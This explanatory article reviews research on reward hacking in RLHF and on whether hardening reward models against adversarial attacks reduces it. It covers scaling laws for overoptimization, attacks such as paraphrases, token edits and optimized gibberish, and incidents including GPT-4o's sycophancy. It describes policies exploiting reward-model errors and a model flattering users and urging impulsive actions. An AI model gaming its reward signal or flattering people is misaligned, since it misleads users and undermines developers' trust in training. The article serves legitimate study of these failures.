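# Does adversarial robustness of a reward model reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

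## How reward models train language models, and how policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, and then use RLHF to improve it with comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Comparisons are practical because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

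People cannot grade every answer the model writes during this last stage, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, on the comparisons to grade them instead. It gives any prompt and response a single score. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

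A reward model's scores only approximate human judgment, and training often ends with a policy whose responses score well but are bad. One proposed remedy is to make the reward model harder to fool with deliberately altered text. A growing number of papers test whether this also makes it harder to exploit in training.

### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one a person preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

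To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to response y on prompt x. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

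−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training would push harder to raise the Ramaphosa score above the Zuma score. When the Ramaphosa score is higher by 3, the loss is only 0.05 and training changes the scores very little.

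The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score means nothing in isolation, and a reward model in effect ranks responses to the same prompt. The loss also depends only on responses in the dataset, so the reward model's scores for other responses are extrapolations.

The label also doesn't record why a response won. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, so a reward model that rewarded only length would still rank this pair correctly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes training a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, with preferences supplied by another language model. To limit length bias, DeepSeek kept the chosen and rejected responses to comparable lengths across the dataset. Matching lengths does not stop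 a reward model from favoring a confident tone or a tidy layout.

### What the policy maximizes

Once the reward model is fitted, developers normally freeze it and train the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the one produced by fine-tuning on example answers. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is computed here by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model would rarely write.

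The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. For example, if the starting model would produce a response once in 1,000 tries and the policy now produces it once in 10, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the response carries a penalty of 0.46. The policy still benefits from the shift if the reward model overrates the response, compared with the alternatives, by more than that. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits both real improvement and gains from exploiting the reward model's errors.

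The penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge because it limits how far the policy can move from the reference model but still trains it to maximize the same faulty score. Some recent large training runs, mostly on reasoning tasks, drop the penalty, and others keep a weak form of it. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty coefficient β was 0.001, and the engineers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to a fixed model.

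### Reward hacking

Every reward model misranks some pairs of responses. On a fixed test set, each mistake lowers accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point and has no further effect. During training, however, the updates favor high-scoring responses, including those the reward model has scored too highly.

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimization, draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets a top score by mistake, testing the reward model on randomly drawn pairs would barely reveal the flaw, yet a batch of 1,000 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such response. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, since each update makes the overrated response more common in the next batch. It also moves the policy toward text unlike anything in the preference data. *Reward Hacking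 in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score on such text.

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises the reward model's score in ways that do not improve true quality, or that lower it. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the score is still rising while true quality falls. A scoring mistake in the reward model leads to reward hacking only when optimization finds the mistake and shapes the policy's behavior around it.

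OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. This slight, unintended preference was enough to make the word more common, even in conversations where the personality was switched off.

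OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious episode. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, but the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In this case, unlike that of the goblins, the users' ratings themselves sometimes favored agreeable answers. A reward model that reproduced those ratings faithfully, and that no doctored text could fool, would therefore still have rewarded flattery.

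*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy reward is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these at 1 and 2, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable.

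This definition is very strict, because a proxy is hackable if any change from one policy in the set to another would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never make that change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy that chooses its actions with some randomness, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist under a mild extra condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later supplied. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a looser definition. It applies to a proxy that tracks true reward reasonably well on the starting policy's behavior, and the proxy is hacked if optimizing it produces a policy with lower true reward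 than the starting policy.

No realistic amount of hardening will make a learned reward model unhackable in the strict sense. Hardening might postpone the point at which true quality starts to fall, or make the fall shallower. Detecting either effect requires measuring true quality throughout training.

### Measuring it with a gold reward

Human judgment is the obvious measure, but collecting enough of it at every stage of many training runs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a synthetic setup that most later experiments have copied. They treated the scores of an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models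 (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. The score from a smaller model is called the proxy reward. Finally, they optimized a policy against the proxy reward and tracked the gold score of its responses, without using that score to update the policy.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, flattened, and then fell. In one example from the experiment, with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and a proxy of 12 million, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

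| Responses sampled (n) | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10 the proxy picks the right answer, a sponge. With more samples, it picks answers with higher proxy scores, including a tornado, which is plainly worse. The gold score then recovers, and the final answer, "a pothole", scores higher than the sponge, which suggests that gold models have limits too. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

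For those averages the researchers found simple formulas. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning the gold reward, counted from zero at the start, follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

and under best-of-n it follows d(a − b·d), where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. In both, a describes how fast true quality improves early on and b how strongly overoptimization eats into the gain. A little calculus on the first formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold reward is back to its starting value at a distance e times greater, which in terms of KL divergence is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Because the peak depends exponentially on a/b, a modest reduction in b moves it a long way out. The formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say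 so; they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, while under reinforcement learning the value of a hardly changed with reward model size. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. Of the two policy sizes tested, the larger did not overoptimize noticeably more. The KL penalty, which was off in the main runs, did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given distance. It acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings.

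Gao and colleagues interpreted the shrinking b as a smooth improvement in the reward model's robustness. They inferred this from the training curves and did not attack any of the reward models with altered text, so their results don't show whether the large models would also have been harder to fool that way. Like every gold-reward experiment, theirs measures the gap between the proxy and gold rewards but misses any gap between the gold reward and what people want. GPT-4o's sycophancy, to the extent that it came from the ratings themselves, is an example of the second kind of gap.

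These were GPT-3-era models, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and added the amount of data to the law. It reports that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence allowed or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence passes roughly that logarithm, further drift adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, which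 is one reason to look for ways to improve the reward model other than collecting more of the same pairs.

### Adversarial examples and the question of transfer

Developers can avoid this problem on some tasks by not using a learned reward. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests, and *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) notes that flattery has no effect on such a program. *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic, on the ground that learned reward models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. It still used learned reward models for general requests, where no program can check whether an answer is helpful, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because more of them might lead to hacking. Rule-based checkers also have loopholes, such as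 rewarding a lucky guess accompanied by invented reasoning. The research on adversarial robustness discussed below concerns learned reward models, which open-ended tasks still depend on.

An adversarial example for a reward model is a response that someone has built or searched for to make the reward model score it wrongly. In the South African question, the correct answer scores 1.2 and "Jacob Zuma" scores 0.4. An attacker might try changes to the wrong answer and find that "Jacob Zuma, as the latest sources verify" scores 1.5. The answer is still wrong, but the reward model now ranks it above the correct one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses this criterion for attacks that edit a response, counting a success when the edited version of a rejected response outscores the chosen one. *Adversarial Training of Reward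 Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses attacks that generate whole new responses, and counts a success when the reward model and the gold reward rank two responses in opposite orders.

Adversarial robustness is how well a reward model keeps its correct ranking under such attacks. It depends on the class of attacks and how hard the attacker may search, so an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, applies only to a particular attacker. Tamber and colleagues let their editing attacks score 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, over 130,000 in all, and found that smaller searches could make a reward model look more robust than it was.

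Adversarial robustness and resistance to reward hacking are different properties, and researchers test them differently. To measure adversarial robustness, they hold the reward model fixed, attack it, and count the successful attacks. To measure resistance to reward hacking, they train a policy on the reward model and track the gold reward or some other trusted measure of quality. Bukharin and colleagues come close to treating the two properties as one when they write that the only reliable way known so far to quantify a reward model's robustness is to measure how long a policy trains on it before hacking begins. If robustness were defined that way, a more robust reward model would necessarily resist hacking better, and there would be nothing to investigate.

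Making a reward model more robust to attack might reduce reward hacking because a policy in training also searches for responses that score high. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adaptive adversary of the reward model. Fixing the weaknesses that an attacker finds should leave the policy fewer to exploit. But the attacker and the policy may find different weaknesses. An attack that swaps and duplicates words produces text that a fluent language model would almost never write, so fixing that weakness might change nothing in training. The policy can also drift toward longer, warmer or more confident answers, which an attack built on small edits would not generate. Finding out whether hardening a reward model against attack reduces reward hacking in a policy trained on it, an effect one can call transfer to training, requires testing the same reward models both under attack and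 in policy training.

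## What attacks on reward models test, and what they find

Success rates vary widely between attacks. Tamber and colleagues measured 2.3% for one and 99.3% for another on the same reward model. Attacks fall into four classes based on what they are allowed to change, and they also differ in the access they need and in what counts as a success.

| What the attack may change | Access it needs | What counts as a success |
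|---|---|---|
| The wording, but not the meaning | None for ready-made rewrites; the parameters for targeted ones | A correct ranking reverses |
| Single characters, words or tokens | The scores; also the parameters in the guided version | The edited bad response outscores the good one |
| Text added to a response | None | A correct ranking reverses or, in looser tests, the score rises at all |
| The whole response | The scores, sometimes from several reward models | A bad response outscores a good reference answer, or the reward model and the gold reward disagree about a pair |

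In attacks that need no access to the reward model, researchers alter test responses in advance, in the same way for every model, and then check whether the rankings stay the same. In attacks that need the model's scores, the attacker submits a text, reads its score, and keeps the changes that raised it. A policy in training has this kind of access. The attacks that need the most access use the reward model's parameters to calculate the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each token (a word or piece of a word) would change the score. The gradient shows which changes are most promising, which greatly reduces the searching needed.

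### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A rewrite attack starts from a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts the attack as successful if rewording reverses the model's ranking even though people would still prefer the same response. Asking people about every reworded pair would be expensive, so these tests rely on changes that clearly should not affect which response people prefer.

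*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs on which the best reward models scored 95% or more. Nine of the changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. Some of the 28 edit characters or add text, so the benchmark also covers parts of the next two classes.

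They tested seven reward models, along with three language models that read both responses and name the better one. The results for one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, give an idea of the range:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Putting quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Deleting one character in 30% of words | 91% | 88% |
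| Paraphrasing the prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Swapping the answer formats in mathematics problems | 95% | 73% |
| Adding misleading comments to code | 93% | 22% |
| Adding the other response's code after each program | 93% | 15% |

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct response puts the final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, which suggests that some of the original accuracy came from recognizing the format.

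The misleading comments were "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one. Comments have no effect on what a program does. At 22% accuracy, the reward model was mostly ranking the programs by their comments, because comments that only confused it would have moved its accuracy toward 50%, the rate for random guessing. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% on this test.

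The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so a ranking on clean data is a poor guide to which reward model is the most robust. The models also had different weaknesses. One jailbreak prompt (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) lowered the accuracy of one of the three language-model judges from 91% to 8%, but lowered the Skywork reward model's accuracy by only one percentage point. Some changes raised accuracy. Adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a pair raised one reward model's accuracy from 70% to 91%. Since both programs had the same comment, it gave no information about which was better, so this gain is as much a sign of instability as a loss would be.

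Eight of the 28 changes are less relevant to reward hacking because they alter only the prompt, which a policy cannot change. Two of those eight put the prompt into a simple cipher, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect a failure to decode it. However, none of the 28 changes was tailored to a particular reward model, and Wu and colleagues expect targeted attacks to do more damage.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tried a targeted attack, which used gradients to find the words with the most influence on the score, had GPT-4o reword the text at those points, and repeated this until the ranking reversed. In one example, a user writes about feeling better when drunk. The reward model at first ranked a reply suggesting breathing exercises above a reply that was glad the user enjoyed alcohol. After the rewording, the ranking reversed. But the new version of the better reply opens with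 a breezy "Wow", so even here the rewording changed the tone a little.

Some kinds of rewrite also change a model's scores more than others. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score a recorded sequence of actions against a written instruction. GPT-5.1's inconsistency was 0.153 on one measure when the attack only substituted words, and 0.300 when it changed the instruction from describing an action to describing a goal, or the reverse. Models built specifically as reward models were much more consistent.

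Counting reversals misses changes that weaken a reward model's preference for the correct answer without reversing it. In the South African example, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 implied a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers the correct answer. If a rewrite raised the wrong answer's score to 1.1, the ranking would stay the same but the probability would fall to 0.52. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss of confidence under ten kinds of change. It calculates how much the probability falls for each pair, then tests whether the average fall is larger than chance would explain and larger than a margin the user has set.

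### Small edits and inserted text

Edit attacks search for changes to a bad response that raise its score. Tamber and colleagues ran three kinds on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The crudest inserts, deletes and swaps characters and words. The second uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. The third takes replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, so the edited text stays more readable. The first and third require only the reward model's scores.

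The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, each with one good response and three bad ones. Before the reward model was hardened, the crude edits pushed 93.3% of the bad responses above the good one, the gradient-guided swaps 95.3%, and the fluent swaps 99.3%. The fluent swaps needed about half as many steps as the gradient-guided swaps, averaging 49 against 94. Keeping a reward model's parameters secret would therefore have offered little protection.

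The high figure for fluent swaps may partly reflect real improvement, because enough swaps can make a bad response less bad. In one of the paper's examples, the bad response is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps in its later steps, it ends by saying that generating racist content is illegal. The first five steps are unchanged, so the response is still bad, but the new ending may explain some of its higher score. Scrambled characters don't raise this doubt, since they rarely improve a response.

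Larger reward models were not reliably harder to attack. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models suffered less from overoptimization, and had interpreted this as greater robustness. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs:

| Parameters | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps |
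|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The middle-sized model did best on all three attacks. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not fit the idea that larger models are more robust in every way. Even if the larger models in Gao and colleagues' experiment were more robust in some sense, they may not have been more resistant to edits.

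Attacks that insert text need no search. Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into the good response and counted any increase in its score as a success. In one case, a polite refusal scored higher after they added a claim that the model had been jailbroken. The attack succeeded in only 2.3% of insertions on the 3-billion-parameter reward model without hardening, compared with 31.2% on a retriever, a model that scores passages for relevance to a search query.

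The 2.3% success rate for insertions isn't comparable with the 93% for crude edits. An insertion only has to raise a score, which is easier than overturning a ranking. But each insertion is a single random attempt, while the editing attacks were long searches. An attacker who tried 100 sentences on each response and kept the best would succeed more than 2.3% of the time.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* used a stricter criterion for its insertions, counting only cases where the reward model's preference reversed. It added a warning to the better response that the answer might be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one. The facts in the responses stayed the same, but a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it carries such a warning, so a reversal here is weaker evidence of a fault than one caused by a lookalike letter.

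### Responses written from scratch

An attacker who may write the whole response has many more options, and can try them all only for the shortest responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token response to a prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 one-token responses and 10 billion two-token responses. At ordinary lengths, any attack examines a tiny fraction of what a policy could write.

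One way to search so large a space is to train another language model to write high-scoring responses. Bukharin and colleagues did this with readable text, using disagreement between reward models to identify undeserved scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped the requirement that the text be readable. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, using nothing from the target except its scores. The main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They tested the attack on 100 prompts with eight responses each:

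| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Optimized gibberish | 43.78 | 100% |

The winning texts consist of repeated fragments, words from several languages and pieces of code. They are clearly worse than GPT-5's answers, so this experiment avoids the doubts about labels that affect tests with paraphrases and fluent swaps.

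The random tokens test whether the reward model scores gibberish more or less arbitrarily, which it might do because it learned from readable responses. If it did, plenty of random gibberish would score high too, and the result would show only that the reward model had never seen such text. But random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and none beat the answer to the same prompt. The reward model usually scores gibberish low, as it should, but it scores particular patterns very high, and optimization found them. Checking the reward model with random tokens would not have revealed this problem.

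The training record supports this explanation. Before any optimization, the attacking model's gibberish had a mean score of −18.15, and only 1.1% of it beat GPT-5's answers. In a second version of the attack, the gibberish averaged 33.64. When Zhang and colleagues cut those texts short, the mean score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full length of 2,048. A test limited to shorter texts would have missed the problem. Both versions also worked on a Skywork reward model built on a different base model, Qwen3-8B, where the gibberish averaged 16.86 and 14.81, against 8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random tokens.

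The attacking model was trained without a KL penalty, and a fixed transformation scrambled its output before scoring. The experiment therefore shows that very bad, very high-scoring responses exist and that training on scores alone can find them, but not that an ordinary policy, which starts from fluent text, would find them.

### How a weak reward model can look strong

Every attack has a search budget, the number of candidate texts it may score. The fixed changes in reWordBench amount to a budget of one per response. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) argues that fixed changes to the text reveal weaknesses in process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, but don't show how easily an optimizer could exploit those weaknesses.

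Tamber and colleagues measured the effect of the budget on a retriever that they had hardened against crude edits. They attacked it, and the same retriever without hardening, with a small search and a large one:

| Candidates scored, at most | Success rate without hardening | Success rate with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| About 131,000 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Hardening prevented almost nine-tenths of the successful attacks under the small search, but only about a fifth under the large one. The defense did make attacks slower, raising the average from 63 steps to 263, with each failed attack counted as 512. But most of the apparent protection under the small search came from stopping the attack early. Tamber and colleagues therefore report the number of steps along with the success rate, and advise against reading a high success rate as proof that a defense did nothing.

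For RLHF, a sensible minimum budget for an attack is the amount of search that training performs, although no budget is correct in general. One of Tamber and colleagues' training runs scored roughly 330,000 responses. It sampled only four per prompt, but what the policy learns from one prompt carries over to the rest.

Gradient masking is a separate problem, which researchers first found in image classifiers. A gradient-guided attack uses the gradient to find small changes that raise the score. Some defenses make the score almost flat around each input, or so jagged that the gradient no longer helps find those changes. The attack then fails, even though inputs that fool the model still exist.

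In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) got around defenses that hide the target model's gradients. They trained a substitute model to imitate the target's outputs and attacked the substitute, and many of the resulting inputs also fooled the target. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recently published defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

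A common check for gradient masking is to attack the hardened model without using gradients. Tamber and colleagues' results allow a version of this check on a reward model they had trained heavily against gradient-guided swaps. The training reduced the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 42.0%. It also reduced the success rate of crude edits, which don't use gradients, from 93.3% to 30.3%. If the training had only hidden the gradients, the crude edits should have worked about as well as before. Fluent swaps, which also don't use gradients, still succeeded 89.7% of the time, a result that would suggest masking if considered alone. Taken together, the results suggest that the reward model probably became more robust to nonsensical edits but stayed weak against readable ones, which means that its robustness didn't transfer across attacks.

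### What a failed attack leaves open

A reward model can withstand every attack of some class, even when the attacks have a large budget and there is no gradient masking, and still give high scores to bad responses. The failed attacks show only that no change of that kind turned a correct ranking into a wrong one.

One reason is that these tests leave out the reward model's ordinary mistakes. Tamber and colleagues discarded every prompt on which any of the reward models they were comparing already ranked a bad response above the good one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* likewise attacked only pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly, since an attack cannot overturn a ranking that is already wrong. But the 3-billion-parameter reward model without hardening was only 65.3% accurate on RewardBench 2, so the attack success rate does not measure a large share of its errors, which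 a policy can exploit without any adversarial editing.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* notes that a reward model can be "robust to paraphrases while remaining systematically miscalibrated". For example, a reward model that favors flattery, as in the GPT-4o episode, could pass all of these tests, because paraphrases, typos and unrelated sentences leave the flattery in place, so they hardly change the score.

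## Which reward errors a policy reaches, and which ones robustness removes

Adversarial robustness might reduce reward hacking because attacks and policy training both search for outputs that the same reward model scores too highly, so correcting the errors that attacks find leaves fewer for the policy to exploit. The reward model can still have errors, as long as the policy doesn't exploit them before training ends.

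Training optimizes a policy far more strongly against the reward model than against a tool that only inspects the finished policy, because no update rewards the policy for getting past that tool. But correcting an error in the reward model helps only if the policy would otherwise have learned to exploit it, and only if the policy can't learn to exploit another error for similar reward.

### A precedent from image classifiers

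An older result from computer vision gives some reason for optimism. An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class, such as "dog" or "crab". Changes too small to see can turn an ordinary classifier's confident "dog" into a confident "crab". *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used adversarially trained classifiers. At each step, the training algorithm searched for the small change to a picture that most increased the classifier's loss, then fitted the classifier to the changed picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the changed picture could be at most 3 away from the original, measured as the straight-line distance between their pixel values.

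The researchers generated each picture by sampling a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the class, then taking 60 steps that raised the classifier's score for that class. The steps could move the image up to a distance of 40 from its starting point, about thirteen times the distance used in adversarial training. The pictures were recognizable and varied, although the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. If reward models behaved the same way, a policy strongly optimized against a robust reward model would write good responses, even far from those covered by adversarial training.

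The quality measurements were less reassuring, because two measures disagreed. The Inception Score, a common measure, depends on how confidently a second classifier recognizes the generated pictures. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, beating the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The other measure compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. On this measure the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN, scoring 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their pictures being in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. A gold reward that shares the proxy's weaknesses could mislead researchers in the same way.

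One of their classifiers, trained only to tell horses from zebras, appeared to associate "horse" with "blue sky", even though its training included adversarial examples with slight changes to every pixel. Raising the horse score of a zebra picture then failed to produce a plausible horse. Adversarial training had not removed this shortcut, which was visible and worked on the training pictures. A reward model's preference for flattery could survive adversarial training in the same way.

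### How far smoothness helps

Adversarial training against small changes to a response is meant to keep the reward model's score from changing much. If the true reward also changes little, an accurate score for one response is some evidence that the scores for similar responses are accurate too.

Take a response on which the reward model's error is at most e, and a second response at distance d from it. Suppose that the learned score changes by at most L1 per unit of distance, and the true reward by at most L2. Between the two responses, the learned score moves by at most L1·d and the true reward by at most L2·d. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so the error at the second response is at most

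e + (L1 + L2)d

With e = 0.2 and L1 + L2 = 0.5, the limit is 0.7 at distance 1 and 5.2 at distance 10. If good and bad responses differ by a point or two, the limit is informative at distance 1 but not at distance 10. The bound therefore gives very little protection when a policy has drifted far from the preference data.

Hardening can lower only L1. If L1 and L2 are both 0.25, reducing L1 to zero still leaves a limit of 2.7 at distance 10. A reward model with L1 = 0 would also give every response the same score, making it impossible to attack but useless for training. L1 also depends on the units of the score, so dividing every score by ten divides L1 by ten without changing any rankings.

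For text, the assumption about the true reward is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose distance is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. "The South African president is Cyril Ramaphosa" is correct, but inserting "not" makes it wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, L2 must be at least 1. With L1 still at 0.25, the limit at distance 1 rises to at least 1.45, which is more than the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one.

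Smoothness is harmful when a one-word edit should change the score a lot. Suppose adding "not" to a sentence should lower its score by 1, but the reward model can change its score by only 0.25 per word. If its error on the original sentence was at most 0.2, its error on the altered one is at least 1 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.55. Adversarial training that treats all one-word edits as harmless would teach the reward model to make this mistake.

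A distance based on meaning would put the two sentences far apart and make the assumption more plausible. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest measuring distance in a language model's internal representations, though they acknowledge that a suitable distance for text is hard to define. They use smoothness to show where a reward model must be wrong. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, two responses within distance δ of each other can differ in true reward by at most Lδ. When the reward model puts them more than K apart, and K is larger than Lδ, at least one of the scores is off. If a share P of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss on those pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

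2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

For example, with Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. This is not negligible, because the total loss on a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 is about 0.05.

Sharp jumps in reward between similar responses imply errors, but a reward model without them can still be inaccurate. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward model may have broad, flat regions of undeserved high scores, and that their theory doesn't rule out a policy settling there. They also note that smoothness may be the wrong assumption for reasoning tasks, where arguably only one exact answer deserves any reward.

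### The best policy for a given reward model

Smoothness concerns errors near known responses, wherever the policy happens to be. To find out which errors a policy will favor, one can solve the training objective exactly. For one prompt, let p0(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, p(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the score. The objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p0(y))

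Now define a candidate policy

p\*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

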